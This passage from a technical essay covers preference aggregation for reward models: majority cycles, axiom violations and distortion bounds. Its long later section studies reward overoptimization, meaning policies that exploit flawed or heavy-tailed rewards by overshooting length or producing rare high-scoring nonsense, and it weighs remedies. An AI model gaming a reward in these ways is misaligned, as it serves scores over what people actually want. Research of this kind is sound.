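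Honest raters can distort the mean too. If a rater always picks the longer response, their estimated ideal point can grow without limit, and one such estimate shifts the mean with it but hardly changes the median.

The median is robust, but it ignores how far away the other raters are. If the third rater wanted 9,000 words instead of 900, the answer would still be 200 words. With the third rater at 900, a developer who cared most about the least satisfied rater would choose 500 words, which is within 400 words of everyone's ideal.

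### Majority cycles in two dimensions

Black's result doesn't extend to responses that differ in two attributes, such as length and technicality. For example, suppose the ideal points of raters A, B and C are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 3. Response X is on side AB, one unit from A. Response Y is on side BC, one unit from B, and response Z is on side CA, one unit from C. The table gives the squared distances.

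| Rater | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Raters B and C prefer response Y to X, A and C prefer Z to Y, and A and B prefer X to Z. Every response loses to another by two votes to one, even though each rater has a consistent ranking.

Average utility still clearly favours the centre of the triangle, which is at a squared distance of 3 from every rater, while X, Y and Z average 4. The centre also beats X, Y and Z in majority votes, but it loses to the midpoint of the side between A and B, which is closer to both of them. That midpoint loses to Y, which loses to the centre.

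The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such cycles usually extend over the whole space. Unless the ideal points have a special symmetry, a series of majority votes can lead from any response to any other. In the triangle, the centre is 1.7 units from each rater. Suppose the first proposal is almost the mirror image of the centre across the line through A and B. A and B vote for it because it is very slightly closer to them than the centre is, although it is much further from C. The second proposal is almost the mirror image of the first across the line through A and C, and the third is almost the mirror image of the second across the line through B and C. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but the last is 6.2, 4.6 and 3.5 units from A, B and C, so all three would rather return to the centre.

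Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. The problem is smaller if many raters' ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, because every line through the centre then has half the raters on each side, and no alternative can win a majority against the centre.

If the raters in the triangle choose without noise, each majority is two-thirds. To fit these majorities, a Bradley-Terry model would need a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, at every step round the cycle, which is impossible when each response has a single score. The best fit gives X, Y and Z equal scores, which at least matches their equal average utilities.

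*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with the same shares to show how a reward model's features affect the problem. It splits the avoidable loss into a part that arises when the features don't distinguish two responses and a part that arises when no score fits the pooled shares. Richer features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, because they expose more cycles. In the paper's experiments, total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. In principle, extra features can't worsen the best possible fit, since a model could give them zero weight, so this result probably reflects limited data or imperfect training.

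### Unanimous and majority preferences in learned rewards

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, properties that a good rule should always have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to learned rewards. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking the model can produce, the learned scores produce that ranking.

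Pareto optimality is more compelling than majority consistency. Average utility always satisfies Pareto optimality, but it violates majority consistency for the three raters whose ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 900 words, where it ranks 400 words above 200. A developer who thinks the mean is right in that case has to reject majority consistency.

A pooled Bradley-Terry model that gives each response its own free score satisfies Pareto optimality, because the Borda count does. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear score can violate both axioms, even if the developer knows every rater's complete ranking. Their proof uses six responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses only four, and the following example is based on that construction. Two raters care only about detail, and a third cares only about warmth. Both attributes are measured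 relative to response P, and P′ is a near-copy of P with slightly more of each.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Rank for the two detail raters | Rank for the warmth rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| P′ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | −0.003 |
| Q | 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0.55 |
| R | 4 | −6 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |

The linear score that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss has weights of about −0.07 on detail and −0.19 on warmth, so more of either attribute lowers a response's score, even though nobody dislikes either one. It therefore ranks P above P′, although all three raters prefer P′. It also violates majority consistency, since a linear score with a positive weight on detail alone would reproduce the majority's ranking.

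The raters disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs determine the weights. Each has a two-to-one majority, which a score difference of 0.69 would fit best. The differences for Q over P, R over Q and R over P can't all be 0.69, so the fitted scores are a compromise. The only weights that give Q and R these scores are negative. Ranking P and P′ correctly would require changing the weights substantially, and it would hardly reduce the loss because the two responses are so similar.

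The mistake is tiny for P and P′ but can be large for new responses. A response with 5 units less detail and 5 units less warmth than P would score 1.3, the highest of all, but every rater would like it less than P.

A more flexible score doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both axioms. They use enough responses to determine every coefficient of the polynomial, arranged so that the best fit again counts both attributes against a response. Then they add a near-copy of one response that all raters like slightly better. The construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for a polynomial of degree d, which is eight for a quadratic.

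This counterexample affects any attempt to represent a whole population by one ideal point. An ideal-point score with an adjustable scale is quadratic, and it can approximate a straight line when the ideal point is very distant. The best fit in the construction is close to a straight line, so a single ideal point can approximate it. The raters in the proof have linear preferences, but raters with very distant ideal points would rank the same responses the same way, so the counterexample also applies to ideal-point raters.

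Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a limit on parameter size can violate Pareto optimality. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the kind of network that language models use.

If a developer instead fits a score for each rater and averages the scores, the average will favor one response over another whenever every rater's fitted score does. The average could still contradict a preference that all the raters share, but only if some of the individual fits are wrong.

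### Repairs

These proofs show that violations are possible, but not how common they are. Whether violations occur depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Hollender and Kraiczy find that linear scores satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often, provided that at least two raters want different things. A developer can rescale the differences to equal length, but covering all directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Majority consistency can fail even with such data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable in this setting, because with two groups of raters it would force the score to switch entirely from one group's wishes to the other's as the groups' shares crossed 50%.

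Ge and colleagues change the training method instead. Training only on majority choices ensures majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their rule satisfies both axioms by filling the ranking from the top. For each position, the eligible responses are those that some linear score could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule places the eligible response that beats the most other responses by majority vote. It assumes that a linear score can reproduce each rater's ranking.

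*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops that assumption. Its method requires the scores to order every unanimous pair, and as many majority pairs as cycles allow, correctly by a fixed margin. It then minimises the slack in the individual scores needed to do this. A second version also penalises each pair that the linear part would misorder without slack, since the linear part has to score new responses alone.

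The second version was tested on rankings from groups of five people, who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of public debate. Each trial combined 500 groups. An ordinary linear Bradley-Terry score reversed 17.5% of the unanimous and majority pairs, while the new method's linear score reversed 1.4%. For unanimous pairs alone, the rate fell from 2.2% to 0.4%.

Most of the improvement is therefore in majority pairs, where a violation may be harmless or even right. The percentages also cover only the pairs used for fitting. Each trial fitted 768 weights to at most 3,000 pairs, so the low rates don't show that the score would rank new responses equally well.

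### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They scale all utilities to lie between 0 and 1. A rater picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic curve and a larger β means more consistent choices. Then

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest average utility that any policy can achieve}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}}$$

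A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

The same ratio can be calculated for a single population, such as the raters at 1, 2 and 9. Let utility be 1 minus 1/64 of the squared distance, which keeps it between 0 and 1 for answers of 100 to 900 words. Average utility is then 0.80 at the mean and 0.74 at the median, so choosing the median gives a ratio of 1.08.

The results for the worst populations are much worse than this. The table gives the bounds for large β and unlimited data. The last column applies when developers limit how far training can move the policy from its starting model, as they usually do. Nash learning trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in the raters' pairwise choices. If the three raters on a line choose without noise, Nash learning would pick the median ideal point.

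| Method | Distortion without a limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on a pooled reward | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, if each rater makes one comparison | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The bounds for standard training also hold for direct preference optimization.

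An example with β = 10 shows why no method can do better than β/2. Suppose 4.8% of raters have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response, while the remaining raters have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. The few raters who want a almost always choose it, and the rest choose against it only slightly more than half the time, so every pair splits 50–50. No method can therefore use anonymous choices to distinguish a from the other responses, although its average utility is five times as high.

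Standard training does worse when the policy must stay close to the original model, because the responses compared to set the scores may differ from those the policy can produce. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the original model almost never writes. In practice the policy can only choose between a and b, but their scores depend on how each does against c. A tiny minority that loves b can give b the higher score, even though a has a far higher average utility. If the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion can be infinite for a fixed β.

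These bounds are worst cases, and the ratio depends on where zero utility is. If every utility rises by the same constant, no choice changes but the ratio moves closer to 1. Ideal-point models have no natural zero, so a distortion of 5 has no fixed meaning for them. These models can still represent a population like the one in the β = 10 example, even if all raters share one scale, because a rater about equally far from every response is nearly indifferent between them. The bounds are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much a given group of raters would lose.

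### Alternatives to one compromise

A developer can avoid choosing a single length by giving different users different responses, or by keeping several rewards and deciding later how to use them. The squared distances for the three raters at 1, 2 and 9 would be as follows.

| What the system does | Rater at 1 | Rater at 2 | Rater at 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the median, 2 | 1 | 0 | 49 | 16.7 |
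| Always gives the mean, 4 | 9 | 4 | 25 | 12.7 |
| Gives 1, 2 or 9 at random | 21.7 | 16.7 | 37.7 | 25.3 |
| Gives each rater their own ideal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A separate reward for each rater, as in PAL and LoRe, suits the situation in the last row. When raters' ideals are far apart and one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else, any shared response gives some raters less utility than a personal one would. Raters also have no reason to exaggerate their preferences, because their choices affect only their own answers.

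The benefit depends on estimating ideal points well from a few choices, and so far tuning on a person's own data has added little to tuning on everyone's. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think. Personal rewards don't help when a group needs one answer, such as a summary for a committee or a moderation decision that applies to everyone.

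**A calibrated set of rewards.** *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 30% of raters prefer the shorter answer, the functions that score it higher should have 30% of the weight. The developer doesn't need to know who made which choice or sort raters into groups.

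A small set of rewards can be fairly accurate however many raters there are. If we drew k raters at random and used their true rewards, the expected squared error in any share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, this bound is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. But the developer can't observe the true rewards, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore add one reward at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Their sets matched the raters' shares better than the best possible single reward that always predicts one side. This is a weak baseline, because such a reward has to treat a 60–40 split as unanimous.

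A more basic difficulty is that many different sets of rewards fit the same shares. Suppose raters split 50–50 on every pair of three responses. Two equally weighted rewards that rank the responses 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 are perfectly calibrated, but so are two that rank them 2-1-3 and 3-1-2. The second set puts half its weight on a reward that ranks response 2 first, though there may be no rater who does.

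Ideal points could help identify the set of rankings behind evenly split comparisons. If the responses lie on a line in the order 1, 2, 3 and every reward must be single-peaked, only the ranking 1-2-3 puts response 1 above response 2, so it must have half of the weight, and only 3-2-1 puts response 3 above response 2, so it must have the other half. This makes the set of rankings and weights unique, although indifferent raters who chose at random would lead to the same set.

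The developer also has to decide how to use the set of rewards. Showing several answers lets users pick, but gives them more to read. Letting users state a preference and matching them to one of the rewards is a coarse kind of personalisation, and Halpern and colleagues argue that a small set limits the risk of echo chambers. Drawing a reward at random for each request preserves variety, which is useful for stories or images. It works badly for answer length, because the average squared distance in the table is exactly twice that of the mean.

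In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits a personal reward model to each rater and uses a selection of these models as a jury. The AI system writes several candidate responses, each model in the jury ranks them by the scores it gives them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When people's values change, the developer fits weights for new raters, as in LoRe, and adds their models to the jury.

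The main advantage is that preferences are combined explicitly. Anyone can check who was on the jury and how each juror ranked the candidates, and the developer can change the voting rule without retraining the models. Freedman also suggests that the flaws of many jurors would be harder for a policy to exploit than those of one reward. The evidence so far comes from a demonstration with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, in which changing either the jury's make-up or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

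A jury still needs a good voting rule. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't change which response wins under this rule, which matters when a language model writes the candidates. But the rule can eliminate the median response. Suppose 11 jurors vote on responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, and four want 100, three want 200 and four want 300. The 200-word response is also the mean of the jurors' ideals and would beat either of the others by seven votes to four, but instant-runoff voting eliminates it first. Copeland's rule, which chooses the response that wins the most pairwise majority votes, would choose it, but near-copies can change the result under that rule.

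## What happens when an AI system is trained against each kind of reward?

A reward model can predict nearly all of a rater's choices and still be a poor training target. Raters compare responses that a policy wrote before training, but training changes which responses the policy writes. If training continues for too long, overoptimization occurs: the learned reward keeps rising while the quality that people want falls. A score that always rises with length seems more vulnerable to this than one that peaks at some length, so ideal-point models might offer some protection.

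### The drift penalty

Developers usually penalise a policy π for drifting from its starting version π₀. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The drift, KL(π‖π₀), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy produces. The drift is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the trained policy gives more probability to responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

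The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y), which gives λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z, and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at its maximum of zero when π equals π\*.

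If one response scores 1 higher than another, optimal training multiplies the odds of writing it instead of the other by e^(1/λ). This factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Real training moves toward this optimum but only approximates it.

### A linear reward and a peaked reward

Suppose responses differ on one attribute, such as the logarithm of length, and y measures it in standard deviations from the starting average. Suppose also that y is normally distributed at the start, every rater's ideal is y = 2, and true utility is −(y − 2)². The starting responses then have an average true utility of −5.

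A developer uses least squares to fit a straight line to the utilities of the starting responses. The utility expands to 4y − y² − 4. Since y² is uncorrelated with y in a standard normal distribution, the line has slope 4, and the learned reward is 4y − 5. Training with this reward produces a normal distribution with the same spread as the starting responses and an average position of 4/λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Average position, linear reward | Average learned reward, linear | True utility, linear reward | True utility, correct peaked reward |
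|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | −5 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 27 | −37 | −0.36 |

As the penalty weakens, the linear reward moves the policy to the ideal and then far past it, while the average linear reward keeps rising. With the correct quadratic reward, the average position is 4/(λ + 2), which never passes 2, and the responses also cluster more closely around the ideal. At λ = 4 and λ = 2, the linear reward gives the better result, but only because it moves the policy further for the same penalty weight; for equal drift, the quadratic reward is better.

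The linear reward would pass most tests before training. It explains 89% of the variance in utility among the starting responses and ranks 99.8% of pairs of them correctly. It misranks a pair only when the pair's midpoint is above 2. Training at λ = 1 moves the average response to 4, so almost every midpoint is then above 2 and the same reward misranks 99.8% of pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit would give a different slope, but any positive slope produces the same policies, though at different penalty weights.

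Best-of-n sampling with the linear reward overshoots more slowly. The best of 40 responses has an average position of 2.2 and a true utility of about −0.25. With 1,000 responses, the figures are 3.2 and −1.7.

### Measured overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies with the gold model.

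The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the drift, these formulas described the change in it:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\;\; d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In the worked example, the linear reward changes true utility by d(4√2 − 2d), which has the same form as the best-of-n formula. This doesn't show that a peaked preference caused the measured curves, since many kinds of error could produce curves of this shape. But Gao and colleagues explain the fall in a way that is close to the example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher everywhere, even where extra length no longer helps. They also report seeing optimised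 policies in other experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

Ordinary noise in the reward has a different effect. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises by only half as much as the learned reward, but it never falls.

The drift penalty didn't improve the trade-off in their experiments. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping early. The worked example behaves the same way, since changing λ shifts the average position of the normal distribution but not its spread.

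Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, and both peaked at almost the same drift. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later experiment with methods that train directly on comparisons, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

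Overoptimization doesn't always happen, at least outside language models. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired simulated tasks, such as moving around a grid, with imperfect rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. In their geometric explanation, a policy can usually improve on both rewards at once early in training. When it reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve, it can only move along that boundary, and the direction that raises the imperfect reward may lower the true one.

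More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a drift of K:

$$\text{gain} \;\approx\; \text{constant}\times\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Once the drift K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more drift can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization, so the paper recommends increasing the allowed drift with log M. Raising the largest possible gain by about 41% would require squaring the number of comparisons. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, for reward models of three sizes and labels without noise.

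The derivation treats each response's true reward as a separate random draw, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. In an ideal-point model, nearly the opposite holds, because a few numbers determine the score of every response. If such a model were exactly right, the limit wouldn't apply. But the reward models in the experiments could also generalise to new prompts, and their gains still followed the formula.

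Fresh comparisons can compensate for a reward with the wrong shape. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains at λ = 4, collects new comparisons, refits the line and trains again, measuring the penalty from the latest policy. The average position goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, because the fitted slope shrinks as the policy approaches the ideal. Repeated training on a linear reward can therefore reach a peak if each step is small. At λ = 1 the steps are too large, and the average position jumps back and forth between 0 and 4.

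### Heavy-tailed errors

A drift penalty may fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that are the sum of true utility and an error. The reward has a heavy upper tail under the starting policy if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve e^(−tx) as x grows. They prove that, in this case, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little drift.

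Suppose, for example, that the starting policy writes a response with a reward of at least t with probability 1/t². Rewards of 10,000 or more then occur once in 100 million responses and average 20,000. A policy that writes such responses 0.1% of the time gains about 20 in average reward for a drift of only 0.01. With rewards of a million or more, the same gain requires only 0.001% of responses and a drift of 0.00015. Nearly all the policy's responses are unchanged, so true utility hardly improves. In the worked example, where the linear reward has a normal distribution, a gain of 20 requires a drift of 12.5.

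Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for cases where the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises true utility without bound.

Researchers checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The rewards for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with little drift. A policy that used the best example from that search in 1% of its responses would drift by 13 and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, although a different reward model could have heavier tails.

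But even light-tailed error can lead to low utility if it isn't independent of utility. In the worked example, the linear reward's error is y² − 1, which is light-tailed, yet true utility falls to −37. Error and utility both depend on y, so a policy trained for high reward ends up producing responses with large error and low utility. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of utility either.

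A distance-based reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, since the negative of a squared distance can't exceed zero. PAL-B's inner product is also bounded. This is an advantage over an unbounded score, but developers can cap any reward.

### Do ideal points protect against overoptimization?

In the worked example, the peaked reward did well because it had the right shape and the right ideal point. A developer has to estimate the ideal point from the starting responses, nearly all of which lie on one side of it. If raters choose without noise, a rater with an ideal of 2 and a rater with an ideal of 3 choose differently on only about 2 in 1,000 pairs. Noisy choices contain more information, because raters become less consistent as the midpoint of a pair approaches their ideal. This information is useful only if utility falls with squared distance.

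The next table gives the true utility after training on a peaked reward whose estimated ideal point may be wrong.

| Penalty weight λ | Estimated ideal 2 (correct) | Estimated ideal 3 | Estimated ideal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.44 | −1.67 | −0.78 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.78 | −0.33 | −2.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −4.20 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | −1 | −9 |

When the ideal is estimated at 5, true utility rises and then falls below its starting value of −5, so a peaked reward can also be overoptimized. But the loss has a limit, unlike the loss from a linear reward. With no effective penalty, the policy settles at the estimated ideal, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate.

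This limit also depends on measuring the right attribute. The training comparisons constrain PAL-A's learned map only for responses like those that raters saw. Suppose one in 10,000 responses before training is nonsense that the map places exactly on the ideal point, while ordinary responses are at distance 1. By the odds formula, the trained policy writes nonsense 0.03% of the time at λ = 1 but 69% of the time at λ = 0.1, even though the reward never exceeds zero.

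Training can also make bad responses more common even when the reward doesn't favor their flaws. If the map doesn't include accuracy, training still affects accuracy when it is related to attributes the map does include. For example, if longer answers contain more errors, a policy that moves towards an ideal point with longer answers will make more errors.

A pooled Bradley-Terry reward can also have a peak, as the earlier example of a small network showed. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the relationship between length and reward in ordinary reward models in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The reward rose almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. The linear reward in the worked example therefore doesn't fairly represent current Bradley-Terry models, though it does fairly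 represent a vector model with length as an attribute.

The two kinds of model may differ beyond the range of the data. A network built from the blocks in that earlier example becomes a straight line beyond its last bend, so if the data stop before the peak, an ordinary reward can keep rising forever. If the map in PAL-A is such a network, the mapped point moves off in a straight line. Its distance from any fixed ideal point eventually grows, so the reward must fall unless the map is flat in that direction. It is unclear whether this matters in practice, because the embeddings of real text may never get that far from the data.

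No published study appears to have trained a language model against a distance-based reward and checked for overoptimization. Chen and colleagues evaluate PAL by how well it predicts choices. Any case that such a reward does or doesn't protect against overoptimization therefore rests on arguments and small calculations like the ones above.

The closest experiment is in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent. As either reward increased, a separate measure of text quality rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of reward values differed from the values at which quality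 peaked for each reward separately.

They then trained policies to reach target values of the rewards instead of maximising them, and reported better evaluation scores. One version stays as close as possible to the starting policy while meeting the targets. In the worked example, a target of 2 for the average position would give that version a true utility of −1, the same as stopping training on the linear reward at the best moment. A correct ideal-point reward can do better because it scores each response separately. A policy can meet an average target by writing some responses that are much too short and others that are much too long, but each of these would lose reward under an ideal-point model.

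Moskovitz and colleagues found the targets by checking where the rewards stopped tracking quality, which requires a trusted measure of quality during training. Ideal points, by contrast, describe how much of something raters want, and nobody wants a reply to match a reference only moderately well.

### Training towards a pooled peak

Even a correctly estimated peak can be bad for some raters. Suppose half the raters have an ideal point at 0 and half at 4. Their average utility is −(y − 2)² − 4, so the best pooled reward is the same peaked reward as before, apart from a constant.

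| Penalty weight λ | Utility, raters with ideal 0 | Utility, raters with ideal 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | −17 | −9 |
| 1 | −2.1 | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| 0.5 | −2.8 | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| Close to 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Average utility improves at every step, but the raters whose ideal is 0 lose utility throughout. A developer who tracked only the average would miss this loss. The reward correctly describes the average, so this isn't overoptimization in the usual sense.

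Gans proves a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of several criteria. Suppose a policy is trained with one set of weights, but a user's weights favour a different response. Strong enough training then serves that user worse than leaving the policy unchanged and using the user's weights to choose the best of its possible responses. In practice, choosing responses this way would mean best-of-n with a personal reward, which takes more computation per answer and works only if the starting policy produces something close to the user's ideal often enough.

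### Bounded rewards and length control

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit the reward without changing the reward model. They subtract the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response and pass the difference through the logistic curve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference. This probability rises quickly at first and levels off at 1.

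In the worked example, if the reference response is at 0, the linear reward is 8 points higher for a response at 4 than for one at 2. At λ = 0.5, that difference multiplies the odds of writing the response at 4 by almost 9 million. Passing the reward through the logistic curve shrinks the difference to about 0.0003, which hardly changes the odds. Bounding the reward removes most of the pressure to overshoot, but it doesn't make the policy prefer 2 to 4, as a correct ideal-point reward would.

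In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used each of several methods to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, for one pass through the data. They then used another language model to judge how often each trained model's answers were better than the starting model's, adjusting for length.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
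| Logistic curve (Fu and colleagues) | 70.8% | 1.3 times |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 3.4 times |
| ODIN, which separates length from quality in the reward | 0% | 4.1 times |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely, so a limit alone isn't enough. ODIN, which was designed to control length, produced the longest answers. The unmodified reward collapsed unusually badly in this setting, so the successful methods look better here than they might elsewhere. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They suspect that much of the benefit with other algorithms comes from stabilising a network that predicts future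 rewards, and GRPO has no such network.

Length penalties address one symptom directly, most simply by subtracting a constant times the length from the reward. If the reward is linear in length, as in the worked example, this lowers the slope from 4 to, say, 3, but doesn't create a peak. The policy still overshoots, only at a lower penalty weight. Zhao and colleagues instead learn the curve that relates length to reward and train the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. This treats the effect of length as a bias, but in the worked example raters care only about length, so removing its effect would leave the policy where it started, at a true utility of −5.

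*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses length only to choose among good responses. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average quality scores more likely and the others less likely. Only the above-average responses get a limited bonus for being shorter, so length can never turn a response that training should encourage into one that it discourages. This kind of reversal happened to about 12% of responses with an earlier method that puts length into the reward itself.

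Across two language models, their method made responses about 32% shorter than training on quality alone did, and kept 98% to 102% of the average quality gain. Two earlier methods kept 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths. All of these runs used a logistic limit on the reward like that of Fu and colleagues, so bounded rewards and length control can work together.

The averages don't show that training on quality alone made one of the models worse at following precise instructions. Its score for that task fell from 53.0 to 40.1, while its creative writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6. Length control didn't repair the loss, as the instruction score with it was 39.0. A reward that works well for one kind of task can therefore work badly for another.

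Other remedies address uncertainty about the reward in general. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores, so an error in one has less influence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy optimized for high ones, while still predicting the raters' choices. An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Several linear rewards fitted to the starting responses in the worked example would all have a slope near 4, so all would score a response at 8 above one at 2. Ideal-point rewards fitted to the same data could place the peak quite differently, and that disagreement could warn a developer that the data don't show where to stop.
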